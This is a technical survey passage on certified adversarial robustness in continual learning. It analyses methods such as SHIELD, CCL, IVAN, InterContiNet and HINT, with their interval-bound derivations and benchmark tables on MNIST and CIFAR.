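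Trusting whichever network can certify its own answer is unsound. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang et al., 2022) proved this for cascades, which try several networks in a fixed order and return the first certified prediction. Suppose that at $x$ the first network has no certificate and the second certifies "cat", so the cascade returns "cat". At a nearby $x'$, the first network may certify "dog", and the cascade returns that instead. Both certificates are valid, but the cascade is not robust at $x$.

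The problem also occurs in practice. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 cascades, their attack succeeded on up to 88% of the images that a cascade classified correctly and supposedly certified. In one case, accuracy under attack was 11%, although the cascade's supposed certified accuracy was 97%. They propose weighted voting as a sound alternative, but voting requires the networks to share the same classes, and separate task networks generally do not.

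### Certifying the label and the task together

A joint certificate has to show that the correct task's entropy stays below that of every other task throughout the box. The condition below is not a published result, but it follows directly from IBP bounds.

Let $s$ be the correct task, with $K$ classes, and let $\delta_j$ be the lower bound on $z_y - z_j$ in its network. Everywhere in the box, the correct class then has a probability of at least

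$$q = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{-\delta_j}} .$$

For a given probability of the correct class, entropy is highest when the other classes share the rest equally. If the certified margin is positive, $q$ exceeds $1/K$, and the entropy of the correct network is at most

$$U = h(q) + (1-q)\log(K-1), \qquad h(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q).$$

For every other task $t$, let $c_t$ be an upper bound on the probability that its network gives to any class in the box. Its entropy is at least

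$$L_t = \begin{cases} h(c_t) & \text{if } c_t \ge \tfrac12,\\ -\log c_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system gives every input in the box the correct label if

$$M_s(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad U < L_t \ \text{ for all } t \ne s .$$

The first inequality ensures that task $s$'s network always picks class $y$, and the second ensures that the system always picks task $s$. With two classes per task, the second inequality requires the smallest gap in the correct network to exceed the largest absolute gap in any other network. This condition fails in the example because 1 is less than 2.5, but it would hold if the vehicle gap never rose above 0.9.

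If tasks share the same classes, as on Rotated MNIST, a switch can be harmless. A weaker condition is then enough for the digit to be right: every network the system might pick must certify the same digit.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, show how to compute $c_t$ with IBP. They bound all the differences between pairs of logits. If $u_{kl}$ is the upper bound on $z_k - z_l$, with $u_{kk} = 0$, then

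$$c_t = \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}} .$$

The training method GOOD is meant to stop a classifier from being confident about images that belong to none of its classes. A task network must likewise avoid being confident about another task's images. GOOD adds a loss that lowers the upper bound on confidence for a large collection of unrelated images. For one CIFAR-10 network trained this way, every image within a radius of 0.01 of a chimpanzee photograph provably gets less than 22.7% confidence for every class. With ten classes, the confidence in the top class cannot be below 10%.

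Such a bound would make task choice much easier to certify. If each task has ten classes and another task's network could reach 90% confidence somewhere in the box, the correct network's confidence would have to be at least about 95% throughout the box. That takes a certified margin of about 5.1 if all nine wrong classes are equally close. If the other network's confidence stayed below 22.7%, 63% confidence and a margin of about 2.7 would be enough. Certifying the label alone requires only a positive margin.

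GOOD suits continual learning for two reasons. First, its guarantees extend to kinds of images absent from training, so a digit classifier could tell letters from digits without having seen any letters. A network trained on an early task must likewise tell later tasks' images from its own without having seen them. Second, GOOD loses almost no accuracy on the classifier's own classes, unlike ordinary certified training. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) obtains similar confidence bounds and also makes confidence decrease far from the training data.

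Similar classes are harder to separate. On CIFAR-10, enforcing the bound on every unrelated training image made the classifier less confident about its own classes, because some of those images shared features with those classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore offer a version that enforces the bound only on the easier images. Split CIFAR-100 could cause the same problem, because Ru and colleagues divide its classes into tasks at random, so two kinds of tree can end up in different tasks.

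A separate task classifier would remove the need to compare entropies. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one on images generated to resemble old tasks, and on Permuted MNIST it identified the task more accurately than the entropy rule. With such a classifier, the joint certificate would consist of two ordinary IBP certificates, one for the task and one for the label. But each new task adds a rival class to the task classifier, which puts its certificates at risk.

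Certified selection already exists for systems of two networks. *Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) combines an accurate network without guarantees, a smaller certified network, and a selector that chooses between them for each image. A prediction counts as certified only if both the selector and the certified network have a certificate.

*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extended this design to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The guarantees hold with high probability for perturbations up to a given Euclidean length. The selector uses the certified network if that network's entropy is below a threshold. On ImageNet, one threshold gave 80.0% clean accuracy and 28.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0. The selector provably chose the certified network for 31.8% of the images at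 that radius, so selection was the main limit on certified accuracy.

Choosing among ten task networks is harder than choosing between the two networks used by Horváth and colleagues. Their networks recognise the same classes, so the wrong choice can still give the right label. They also report that with deterministic certificates, the kind IBP produces, a separately trained selector worked much better than entropy.

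### SHIELD's class-incremental results

*SHIELD* compares its method with HNET on the four benchmarks after the last task, using the entropy rule to choose the task from the attacked image. A prediction counts as correct only if both the task and the class are right. All figures are percentages. The guessing column assumes a random choice among all combinations of task and class (50 on Split miniImageNet and 100 on each of the others).

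| Benchmark | Guessing | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 1 | SHIELD | 97.46 | 79.76 | 97.21 | 77.76 |
| | | HNET | 93.97 | 3.96 | 89.16 | 12.02 |
| Rotated MNIST | 1 | SHIELD | 42.32 | 36.90 | 39.12 | 12.01 |
| | | HNET | 38.64 | 7.77 | 31.86 | 3.00 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 1 | SHIELD | 23.11 | 15.17 | 13.08 | 9.80 |
| | | HNET | 21.15 | 10.57 | 13.47 | 11.91 |
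| Split miniImageNet | 2 | SHIELD | 19.16 | 12.66 | 9.65 | 9.53 |
| | | HNET | 12.84 | 2.06 | 4.33 | 6.19 |

SHIELD is ahead on every benchmark, both on clean images and under AutoAttack, where its lead on Permuted MNIST is almost 76 points. On Split CIFAR-100 the methods are close, and HNET does slightly better under PGD and FGSM. All of SHIELD's scores are well above chance, but only those on Permuted MNIST are high.

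Most of the clean accuracy that SHIELD loses on the other benchmarks comes from choosing the wrong task. The results were probably obtained with Interval MixUp, since 97.46% on Permuted MNIST exceeds the 93.58% that SHIELD without it reached when it knew the task. If the networks are those from the main experiments, dividing the two clean accuracies gives the share of correctly labelled images for which the entropy rule also finds the right task:

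| Benchmark | Clean, task known | Clean, task guessed | Right task found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 97.96 | 97.46 | 99% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.32 | 42.32 | 43% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 67.45 | 23.11 | 34% |
| Split miniImageNet | 62.67 | 19.16 | 31% |

A random choice among ten tasks would be right 10% of the time. On Rotated MNIST, the score is lower than SHIELD's accuracy at recognising digits, because a prediction from the network for a neighbouring angle counts as an error even when it classifies the digit correctly.

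Attacks make it even harder to choose the right task. On Rotated MNIST under FGSM, SHIELD classified 83.03% of the images correctly when it was given the task, but 12.01% when it had to infer the task. The attack therefore disrupted the choice of network much more than the labels within the right network. On Split CIFAR-100, 94% of correct classifications remained correct under AutoAttack when the task was given, compared with 66% when it was inferred.

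Even these figures may be too high, because Krukowski and colleagues do not specify whether the attacks targeted the choice of task or only the label within the correct network. An attack on the task choice could succeed by making another network confident, without changing the label that the correct network predicts.

The AutoAttack scores are particularly doubtful. As in the task-incremental experiments, accuracy on Split miniImageNet was lower under FGSM than under AutoAttack at the same radius. On Rotated MNIST, accuracy was 12.01% under FGSM and 36.90% under AutoAttack, although FGSM's radius was only a quarter larger. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to change the label. If it attacked only the correct task's network, the system would often have chosen the task from an unperturbed image, which could explain the gap.

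In their conclusion, Krukowski and colleagues describe SHIELD as the first method to demonstrate "substantial certified robustness" in class-incremental learning, but their class-incremental table contains only accuracy under attack. Their verified accuracies come from the task-incremental experiments and do not cover the choice of task.

The attacks limit the accuracy that a certified version of these networks could achieve. If the FGSM result on Split miniImageNet is right, verified accuracy there is at most 9.53% at a radius of 2/255. Checking the joint condition would lower this maximum. IBP would have to run each image through all ten networks, which takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary forward passes.

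## Carrying stored certificates through retraining

Pham and Sun designed certified continual learning (CCL) to keep old certificates valid while a single network learns from new data. CCL stores the certificates of selected images, uses them to guide retraining, and repairs the network if a stored certificate still fails.

### A certificate as a chain of intervals

CCL stores the intermediate steps of a proof as well as its result. For a network with layers $f^0, \dots, f^{k-1}$, a stored certificate is a sequence $\phi^0, \dots, \phi^k$ of constraints on the neurons' values. The first constraint, $\phi^0$, describes the perturbation box. The sequence is a proof if it meets two conditions:

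- Whenever the values entering layer $l$ satisfy $\phi^l$, the values leaving it satisfy $\phi^{l+1}$.
- Any logits that satisfy $\phi^k$ give the correct label.

In practice, each constraint consists of one interval per neuron. Pham and Sun give the last two intervals for an image of a 1, in a network trained only on the digits 0 and 1. The logit for 0 lies in $[-3.70, -3.45]$ and the logit for 1 in $[2.58, 2.76]$, so the certified margin is 6.03.

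After an update, one can test each layer separately against its stored intervals, as in the method of Cheng and Yan. With intervals, this takes the same arithmetic as rerunning IBP, so it saves no computation. It also can't certify more images, because if every layer passes, the new IBP bounds lie inside the stored intervals and a fresh IBP run succeeds too. The advantage of a stored chain is that it shows which neurons have left their ranges, and a repair can start with those.

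The intervals in these experiments come from DeepPoly rather than plain IBP. DeepPoly tracks linear relations between neurons, so its intervals can be narrower than those computed layer by layer with interval arithmetic. For example, in the small network after update C, the second layer undoes the first. DeepPoly finds the exact logit ranges, $[1.7, 2.3]$ and $[0.7, 1.3]$. Interval arithmetic that starts from the stored hidden ranges gives $[1.4, 2.6]$ and $[0.4, 1.6]$, which do not fit inside the DeepPoly ranges. The layer test can therefore reject a valid certificate even if no weight has changed, so a failed test should lead to a new DeepPoly run before any repair.

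A stored chain also contains no intervals for classes that the network learns later. Once the network has outputs for classes 2 and 3, only a new verification run can prove that the output for class 1 is higher than theirs.

### Samples and penalties during retraining

Retraining starts from a copy of the old network. When new classes arrive, CCL adds neurons to every layer. The new neurons take input from the old ones but don't feed into them, so the old neurons would keep their values if their weights were frozen. But Pham and Sun let the old weights change slightly, because old features may need adjusting for the new data.

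CCL then draws up to ten random points from the box around each certified image and adds them to the training data. The old network labels these points, and the certificate guarantees that the labels are correct. Ten points for each of 25 certificates makes 250 extra examples. CCL keeps the number small because these points do not follow the distribution of the original data.

The training loss adds two penalties to the usual classification loss $\ell$:

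$$L = \ell + \alpha \sum_i \sum_{j:\,x_j \in \phi_i^0} \sum_{l=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(x_j^l, \phi_i^l\big) + \beta\,\|\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_{\text{old}}^0\|^2 .$$

Here $x_j^l$ are the neuron values that training example $x_j$ produces at layer $l$. For each neuron, the distance is zero if its value $v$ lies in the stored interval $[a, c]$, and $(v - \tfrac{a+c}{2})^2$ otherwise. With an interval of $[1.7, 2.3]$, a value of 2.2 gives a distance of zero and a value of 2.4 gives a distance of 0.16. When the network has gained neurons, the last term keeps the old weights near their earlier values $\theta_{\text{old}}^0$. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.001.

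Only examples inside a certified box contribute to the first penalty. Images of new classes practically never lie inside one, so this penalty acts only on the sampled points.

Random samples are a weak test of whether the whole box stays within the stored intervals. With a radius of 0.01, an attacker can shift the value of a first-layer neuron with 784 weights of equal size $w$ by $0.01 \cdot 784\,w = 7.84w$. A uniformly random point typically shifts it by about $0.16w$, because most of the pixel changes cancel. Ten random points can therefore all produce activations within the stored intervals even when other points in the box do not.

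### Repairing a broken certificate

After training, CCL tests the stored chains. If a chain fails, CCL reruns DeepPoly, and if that proof succeeds, it replaces the old intervals with the new ones. CCL changes the weights only if the proof fails.

The ideal repair would be the smallest weight change that restores every chain, but finding it is usually impractical. CCL instead adjusts one neuron's bias at a time, a step that Pham and Sun call model clipping. Suppose a neuron has the stored interval $[a, c]$, and its weighted input lies between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ when the neurons before it stay in their own stored intervals. The neuron then stays in its interval if its bias $b$ satisfies

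$$a - s_{\min} \;\le\; b \;\le\; c - s_{\max} .$$

CCL uses the midpoint of this range. Each repair depends only on the previous layer's stored intervals, so repairing one layer doesn't disrupt the next.

In the original two-input network, the first logit has the stored interval $[1.7, 2.3]$ and the second has $[0.7, 1.3]$. Suppose retraining changes the first logit from $h_1$ to $0.9h_1 - 0.5$. Its range becomes $[1.03, 1.57]$, which overlaps the second logit's range, and the network misclassifies the permitted input $(1.7, 1.3)$. Since $0.9h_1$ lies in $[1.53, 2.07]$, the bias must be between $1.7 - 1.53 = 0.17$ and $2.3 - 2.07 = 0.23$ to keep the logit within its stored interval. CCL sets the bias to 0.20, which gives the logit a range of $[1.73, 2.27]$ and a certified margin of 0.43.

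If retraining instead produces $1.1h_1 - 0.7$, no bias can keep the output within the stored interval. The weighted input now lies in $[1.87, 2.53]$, so the bias would have to be both at least $-0.17$ and at most $-0.23$. This range is 0.66 wide, the stored interval is only 0.6 wide, and changing the bias can't narrow the range.

CCL then relaxes the stored intervals using Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. An interpolant is a condition that follows from the stored intervals, implies the correct label, and involves only variables common to both. One interpolant here is "the first logit exceeds the second by at least 0.4". Raising the upper limit of the first logit cannot violate this condition, so CCL replaces $c$ with $c + K|c|$. With the default $K = 1$, the limit rises from 2.3 to 4.6. The bias can now lie anywhere between $-0.17$ and 2.07, and the midpoint, 0.95, restores the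 certificate.

A bias of $-0.17$ would also have restored it. CCL uses the midpoint instead, which raises the first logit by 1.65 on every input and makes the network more likely to predict the first class. With $K = 3$ the increase would be 3.95. This may explain why accuracy fell steeply as Pham and Sun increased $K$, before levelling off at $K = 3$.

They could test this on only one network, since just one of the 45 models in their main experiments needed clipping. It was an aircraft collision-avoidance network, and the forbidden advice was the first of its five outputs. At first, no bias would work for any of the outputs. For the second output, for example, the weighted input had a range 3.96 wide, but the stored interval was only 0.91 wide. The interpolant required the third output to exceed the first by 0.288, so CCL could raise the third output's upper limit from 2.39 to 4.77 and lower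 the first output's lower limit from $-3.35$ to $-6.70$. New biases for those two outputs restored the property, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%.

With several certificates, each neuron's bias must satisfy all of them. CCL adds the certificates one by one. If a new one leaves no permissible bias for some neuron, CCL drops that certificate and undoes the changes made for it. The soundness theorem therefore guarantees only that the certificates CCL keeps are valid.

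### Certificates kept after one round of retraining

In their main image experiments, Pham and Sun trained a network on five classes and certified 25 test images, then retrained it on the other five classes. At the end, the network had to choose among all ten classes, as in class-incremental learning. The radius was 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. In the table, "samples" means adding the random points from the certified boxes without the rest of CCL, and "old data" means 20% of the original training images. Accuracy is in per cent.

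| Retraining | Certificates, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Certificates, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0 of 25 | 46.9 | 0 of 25 | 37.0 |
| New data and samples | 25 | 75.3 | 25 | 29.6 |
| Full CCL | 25 | 74.7 | 25 | 33.0 |
| New and old data | 23 | 93.0 | 4 | 46.8 |
| Full CCL with old data | 25 | 93.2 | 25 | 39.8 |

CCL kept every certificate, with or without old data, and added little training time. On CIFAR-10, it took 7 minutes 57 seconds, compared with 7 minutes 26 seconds for ordinary retraining on new data.

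The radii are very small, however. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, so a CIFAR-10 box of radius 0.001 contains no 8-bit image other than the original. The smaller of the two standard radii for this dataset, 2/255, is almost eight times as large. With boxes this small, many of the 21 certificates lost with old data were probably label failures.

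### Five stages

In the longer experiment, the classes arrived in pairs, and the 25 certified images came from the first pair. Each cell gives the accuracy on all classes learned so far, in per cent, followed by the number of certificates that still held. These are the MNIST results:

| Classes learned | New data only | New data and samples | Full CCL | New and old data | Full CCL with old data |
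|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 (25) | 100.0 (25) | 100.0 (25) | 100.0 (25) | 100.0 (25) |
| 4 | 48.1 (0) | 88.1 (25) | 91.1 (25) | 97.4 (22) | 97.8 (25) |
| 6 | 30.9 (0) | 56.8 (25) | 60.1 (25) | 93.3 (24) | 93.7 (25) |
| 8 | 24.6 (0) | 44.1 (25) | 44.8 (25) | 91.7 (24) | 92.3 (25) |
| 10 | 19.5 (0) | 33.4 (25) | 34.2 (25) | 90.1 (25) | 89.5 (25) |

On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Classes learned | New data only | New data and samples | Full CCL | New and old data | Full CCL with old data |
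|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.7 (25) | 88.7 (25) | 88.7 (25) | 88.7 (25) | 88.7 (25) |
| 4 | 38.9 (0) | 53.3 (25) | 52.2 (25) | 67.9 (18) | 57.4 (25) |
| 6 | 26.9 (0) | 39.4 (25) | 40.6 (25) | 48.6 (15) | 45.7 (25) |
| 8 | 22.3 (0) | 31.5 (25) | 30.4 (25) | 46.1 (17) | 38.6 (25) |
| 10 | 17.4 (0) | 19.5 (25) | 18.2 (25) | 45.8 (8) | 33.8 (25) |

Without old data, CCL's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 18.2%, less than one point above ordinary retraining, although it kept all 25 certificates. With old data, it kept 17 more certificates than ordinary retraining, but its final accuracy was 12 points lower. Pham and Sun suggest that the penalties restrict the weights too much for the network to learn the new classes well. On MNIST, CCL's final accuracy was less than one point below that of ordinary retraining.

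### Why sampling alone was enough

In both experiments, using the random points alone preserved all 25 image certificates, so the penalties and clipping could not improve the count. They raised accuracy slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others. The full method did better only on the collision-avoidance networks, where it preserved the property in all 42, compared with 41 for the random points alone.

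Sampling works here because it amounts to replaying the certified images. Each sampled point differs from its image by at most 0.01 per pixel, so the network trains on ten nearly identical copies of each image, all with the correct label. On CIFAR-10, replaying 20% of the old training set (about 5,000 images) preserved fewer certificates than replaying 250 sampled points, because the old training images include none of the certified test images.

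Replaying an image mainly helps the network keep classifying it correctly. At these radii, that may be enough to preserve the certificate too. For the image of a 1 described earlier, the centres of the two logit intervals are 6.25 apart, and the perturbation box reduces the margin by only 0.21. The intervals would have to become about 30 times as wide before they overlapped. As long as the network stays confident about the image, its sensitivity to perturbations can therefore grow a great deal without invalidating the certificate.

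At larger radii, the box takes up more of the margin, and random points inside it are a poor substitute for attacks or interval bounds. These experiments therefore don't show that sampling would preserve certificates at a radius of 0.1 or 0.3 on MNIST.

A certificate also contains its image, as the centre of the box $\phi^0$, so CCL does not suit applications that forbid storing old images, even though it can work without the original training set.

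### Protected images and the rest of the task

After all five MNIST stages with full CCL and no old data, the accuracy on individual digits was as follows:

| Digits | Protection in the last stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 25 stored certificates | 64.4% and 78.1% |
| 2 to 7 | None | 0.0% |
| 8 and 9 | Current training data | 95.2% and 96.9% |

The digits 2 to 7 had no certificates, so the last round of training did not penalize the network for forgetting them. If a network misclassifies every 4, it has no robustness on that digit, regardless of how many certificates it keeps for 0 and 1.

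The 25 images are unrepresentative even of the 0s and 1s. The network misclassified more than a third of the 0s and more than a fifth of the 1s, but none of the 25. If those images were typical, the chance of classifying them all correctly would be about one in 4,000. The difference could be partly because images with certificates are easier than average, but the network had also trained on points around these 25 in every round.

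The MNIST test set contains 2,115 images of these two digits. Based on the published figures, verified accuracy on the first task could be anywhere from 1.2% to 72%. It would be 1.2% if only the 25 certificates hold, and it can't exceed 72% because the network still labels only that share of the images correctly.

Pham and Sun point out that in real applications, later tasks may come with their own certificates, which would protect more of the classes. More certificates would also constrain the weights more, and old and new requirements might conflict. If accuracy falls too low or CCL cannot repair the certificates, they recommend training a new network from scratch. Reusing old training data is a more reliable remedy for the forgotten digits. With 20% of the old data, CCL's final accuracy ranged from 74.8% on the digit 5 to 97.9% on the digit 1.

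### Reusing a proof to verify faster

CCL depends on rerunning a verifier after retraining, and Pham and Sun acknowledge that this step limits the size of the networks it can handle. Incremental verification aims to speed up this step by reusing parts of the old proof.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* presents IVAN, a tool for complete verifiers that use branch and bound. The verifier's splits on ReLUs form a tree, with the original problem at the root and the proved cases at the leaves.

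In one small example with four ReLUs, the verifier must show that an output quantity is never negative. Its first lower bound is $-7$, which is inconclusive. After four splits it has proved five final cases. The tree has nine nodes, each of which required the verifier to compute a bound. Verifying a slightly changed network from scratch also takes nine bounds. IVAN reduces this number in two ways:

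- It starts from the five final cases and skips the four larger problems that were too hard to prove directly the first time. This takes five bounds.
- It removes splits that did little to improve the bounds in the old proof. In the example, it drops the first split and one of the two branches below it, which leaves three cases.

The new network satisfies the property in all three cases, so three bounds complete the proof. The result is sound even if the networks differ greatly, because the remaining cases still cover every input and IVAN computes each bound with the new weights. If a case fails, IVAN splits it further, favouring ReLUs whose splits helped in the old proof.

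On MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits, IVAN was on average (geometric mean) 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.54 to 1.73 seconds, a 43-fold speed-up. The gain depends on how much the weights change. The table gives the speed-up for five networks. A value below 1 means IVAN was slower than verification from scratch.

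| Network | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random change of 2% | Random change of 5% | Random change of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

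When every weight changed by 10%, four of the five networks took longer to verify with IVAN, because the old splits no longer suited the changed networks. Learning a new task may well change the weights by more than that. IVAN also assumes that the architecture stays the same, but Pham and Sun's image networks gain neurons with every task.

A sequence of ten tasks takes 55 verification runs, 45 of which are repeats. If the updates were as small as rounding errors, a 2.4-fold speed-up on the repeats would be worthwhile, because it would reduce the total to the equivalent of about 29 runs.

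For updates to the last layer alone, the same work derives how large a change the old case splits can tolerate. If the matrix of weight changes has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most

$$\delta = \frac{|m|}{\|C\|\,\eta},$$

the old splits still settle the question. Here $m$ is the lower bound from the old proof, $C$ is the vector that combines the outputs into the quantity to be bounded, and $\eta$ is the greatest length of the vector entering the last layer. In the two-input network, $m$ is 0.4, $C$ is $(1, -1)$ and $\eta$ is the length of $(2.3, 1.3)$, about 2.64, so $\delta$ is 0.107. Update A changes one last-layer weight by 0.1, which is just within the limit.

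Other methods store a region at an intermediate layer. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) compute boxes of neuron values from which the rest of the network provably gives the correct label. For a changed network, they first check that each box is still valid. If the values from an input region fall inside a valid box, the verifier can stop at that layer.

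This saves time when many input regions share a box. To verify an MNIST image against changes to any two-by-two-pixel patch, for example, a verifier has to handle 729 regions. On networks with rounded weights, the median speed-up across patch attacks and four other kinds of perturbation was 1.55. For the perturbations in this report, which can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, each image has only one region, and Ugare and colleagues found that creating the stored boxes took more time than it saved.

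The choice of stored boxes affects the speed-up, even with many regions on an unchanged network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) tested 750,000 regions from ten MNIST images using interval bounds. On one network, boxes chosen by an existing strategy covered 28.7% of the regions and gave a speed-up of 1.02. Boxes chosen by a strategy tuned to that network covered 92.0% and gave a speed-up of 1.40.

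IBP is already fast, so it gains little from reusing proofs, and incremental verification is best kept for the images that IBP no longer certifies. Many of these may have permitted inputs that the updated network misclassifies. Olive, a later tool presented by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, is designed to find such inputs quickly. It uses the old proof to rank the cases by how likely they are to contain a misclassified input, then checks the most likely first. On 1,445 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Olive clearly outperformed IVAN when such an input existed and performed about as well when the network was robust.

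## Guarantees that hold for every weight update inside a box

The certificates described so far cover a box of images but only one set of weights. Interval arithmetic can also cover one image and a box of weights. A weight box gives each weight a range such that a stated property provably holds for every combination of weights within those ranges. Training can then continue on any data for any number of tasks, and the property still holds as long as every weight stays in its range. Checking this doesn't require the old images.

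In continual learning, that property has so far been accuracy on unperturbed images. For an image $x$ with label $y$, a weight box $\Theta$ proves that every wrong class $j$ satisfies

$$z_y(x;\theta') > z_j(x;\theta')\ \text{ for all } \theta' \in \Theta .$$

A certificate protects a fixed network against attacks, while a weight box protects a changing network against forgetting. Neither implies the other.

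### Propagating ranges of weights

Suppose a layer's weight matrix can be any $W+E$ with $|E_{ij}| \le R_{ij}$, and the values entering the layer can be any $m+d$ with $|d_j| \le r_j$. The output is

$$(W+E)(m+d)+b = (Wm+b) + Wd + Em + Ed .$$

Bounding the last three terms separately puts the output in a box with centre $Wm+b$ and radius

$$r' = |W|\,r + R\,|m| + R\,r .$$

With fixed weights, $R$ is zero and the rule reduces to ordinary IBP. Letting the bias vary over an interval adds that interval's radius to the output radius, and the activation step stays the same. When the input is a single image, $r$ is zero in the first layer and only $R|m|$ remains. But that layer's output is a box, so every later layer needs all three terms.

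Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use this centre-and-radius form, which takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. Its bounds are slightly loose because the three terms may not reach their extremes together. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) instead multiply the endpoints of the ranges. The product of a weight in $[a,b]$ and a value in $[c,d]$ lies between the smallest and the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. Summing these ranges gives the exact range of a single neuron.

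In the two-input network from the earlier sections, let every first-layer weight move by up to $p$ while the last layer stays fixed. On the image $(2,1)$, each neuron can change by at most $2p + p = 3p$. The logits therefore lie in $[2-3p,\,2+3p]$ and $[1-3p,\,1+3p]$, and the margin is at least $1-6p$. This is positive for every $p$ below $1/6$, so the predicted label cannot change.

That guarantee does not cover attacks on the input. At $p = 0.1$, training may change the rows of the first layer from $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(0.9,-0.1)$ and $(0.1,1.1)$. The unperturbed image then has logits of 1.7 and 1.3, so the network still classifies it correctly. An attack of radius 0.3 can change the input to $(1.7,1.3)$, which has logits of 1.40 and 1.60, so the network misclassifies it.

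### InterContiNet

Wołczyk and colleagues introduced weight boxes to continual learning with a method called InterContiNet. Each weight has a centre and a radius, and the network makes its predictions with the centres. Training on each new task has two phases:

1. Ordinary training moves the centres, but only within the ranges left by the previous task.
2. The centres stay fixed. Each radius starts at the largest value that still fits inside the old range, and training on the worst-case loss over the box shrinks the radii. It stops once the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the current training accuracy.

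For example, if a weight's old range is $[1,3]$ and its centre moves to 2.6, the largest radius that fits is 0.4, so the new range is at most $[2.2,3.0]$.

Each box lies inside all the earlier ones, so a guarantee for an old task continues to hold. (One inequality in the paper's theorem is printed backwards, but the guarantee follows from the nesting.) On Split FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, accuracy on the first task was 95.3%. With 95% chosen as the share of accuracy to preserve, it could never fall below about 90.5%.

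The guarantee applies to the training images, so test accuracy may fall further. The method also excludes batch normalisation, because its running averages may change later. In the class-incremental setting, the network has all ten output neurons from the start. This requires knowing the number of classes in advance, but it lets the guarantee cover rival classes introduced later.

The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over five tasks, and the share of training accuracy that InterContiNet had to guarantee. Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs on new images.

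| Benchmark and setting | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, task-incremental | 97.01 | 97.03 | 98.93 | 90 |
| Split MNIST, domain-incremental | 76.90 | 82.76 | 77.77 | 80 |
| Split MNIST, class-incremental | 18.90 | 49.37 | 40.73 | 80 |
| Split CIFAR-10, task-incremental | 67.33 | 93.03 | 72.64 | 10 |
| Split CIFAR-10, domain-incremental | 70.26 | 76.97 | 69.48 | 10 |
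| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 11.83 | 13.89 | 19.07 | 10 |

The guarantees are substantial on MNIST but nearly worthless on CIFAR-10, where the guaranteed accuracy on a two-class task is about 10% or less, while guessing gives 50%. Actual accuracy can stay far above the guarantee. On domain-incremental Split FashionMNIST, first-task accuracy stayed above 90% throughout the sequence, even with a guaranteed accuracy of only 5%.

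### HINT

Training a separate range for each weight is difficult when there are very many weights. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska et al., 2024) therefore puts the ranges on the task embeddings of a hypernetwork, a design SHIELD also uses. IBP passes a box of embeddings through the hypernetwork and returns a range for every weight of the classifier. The rule for interval weights then bounds the classifier's logits on each image. As in SHIELD, a penalty protects the weights generated for old tasks.

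One version of HINT produces a single classifier for all tasks. In an embedding with $M$ coordinates, each coordinate of task $t$ has a range with centre $(\gamma/M)\cos(a_t)$ and radius $\gamma/M$, where $a_t$ is trainable and $\gamma$ is a constant. The centre is never farther from zero than the radius, so every task's box contains the zero embedding and the boxes always overlap. After training, the hypernetwork generates one classifier from the centre of the overlap and is no longer needed. An overlap does not ensure good performance, and this classifier reached only about 15% accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 with 20 classes per task.

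The theorem behind HINT states that if, at the end of the sequence, every embedding in each task's box still produces a classifier that solves the task, then any embedding in the overlap of the boxes produces a classifier that solves them all. This condition is hard to ensure because the hypernetwork's weights keep changing and only a penalty restrains them. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how well this penalty works. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparison because, without hard constraints on those weights, it is not strictly sound.

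For convolutional classifiers, HINT uses a shortcut that makes the bound invalid even for a fixed hypernetwork. It evaluates the classifier once with all weights at their lower ends and once with all at their upper ends, and treats the two results as the limits of the output. For example, a network might multiply an input of 1 by a weight in $[0,1]$, apply a ReLU, and multiply the result by a weight in $[-1,1]$. The two evaluations give 0 and 1, but weights of 1 and $-1$ give $-1$, which is outside those limits.

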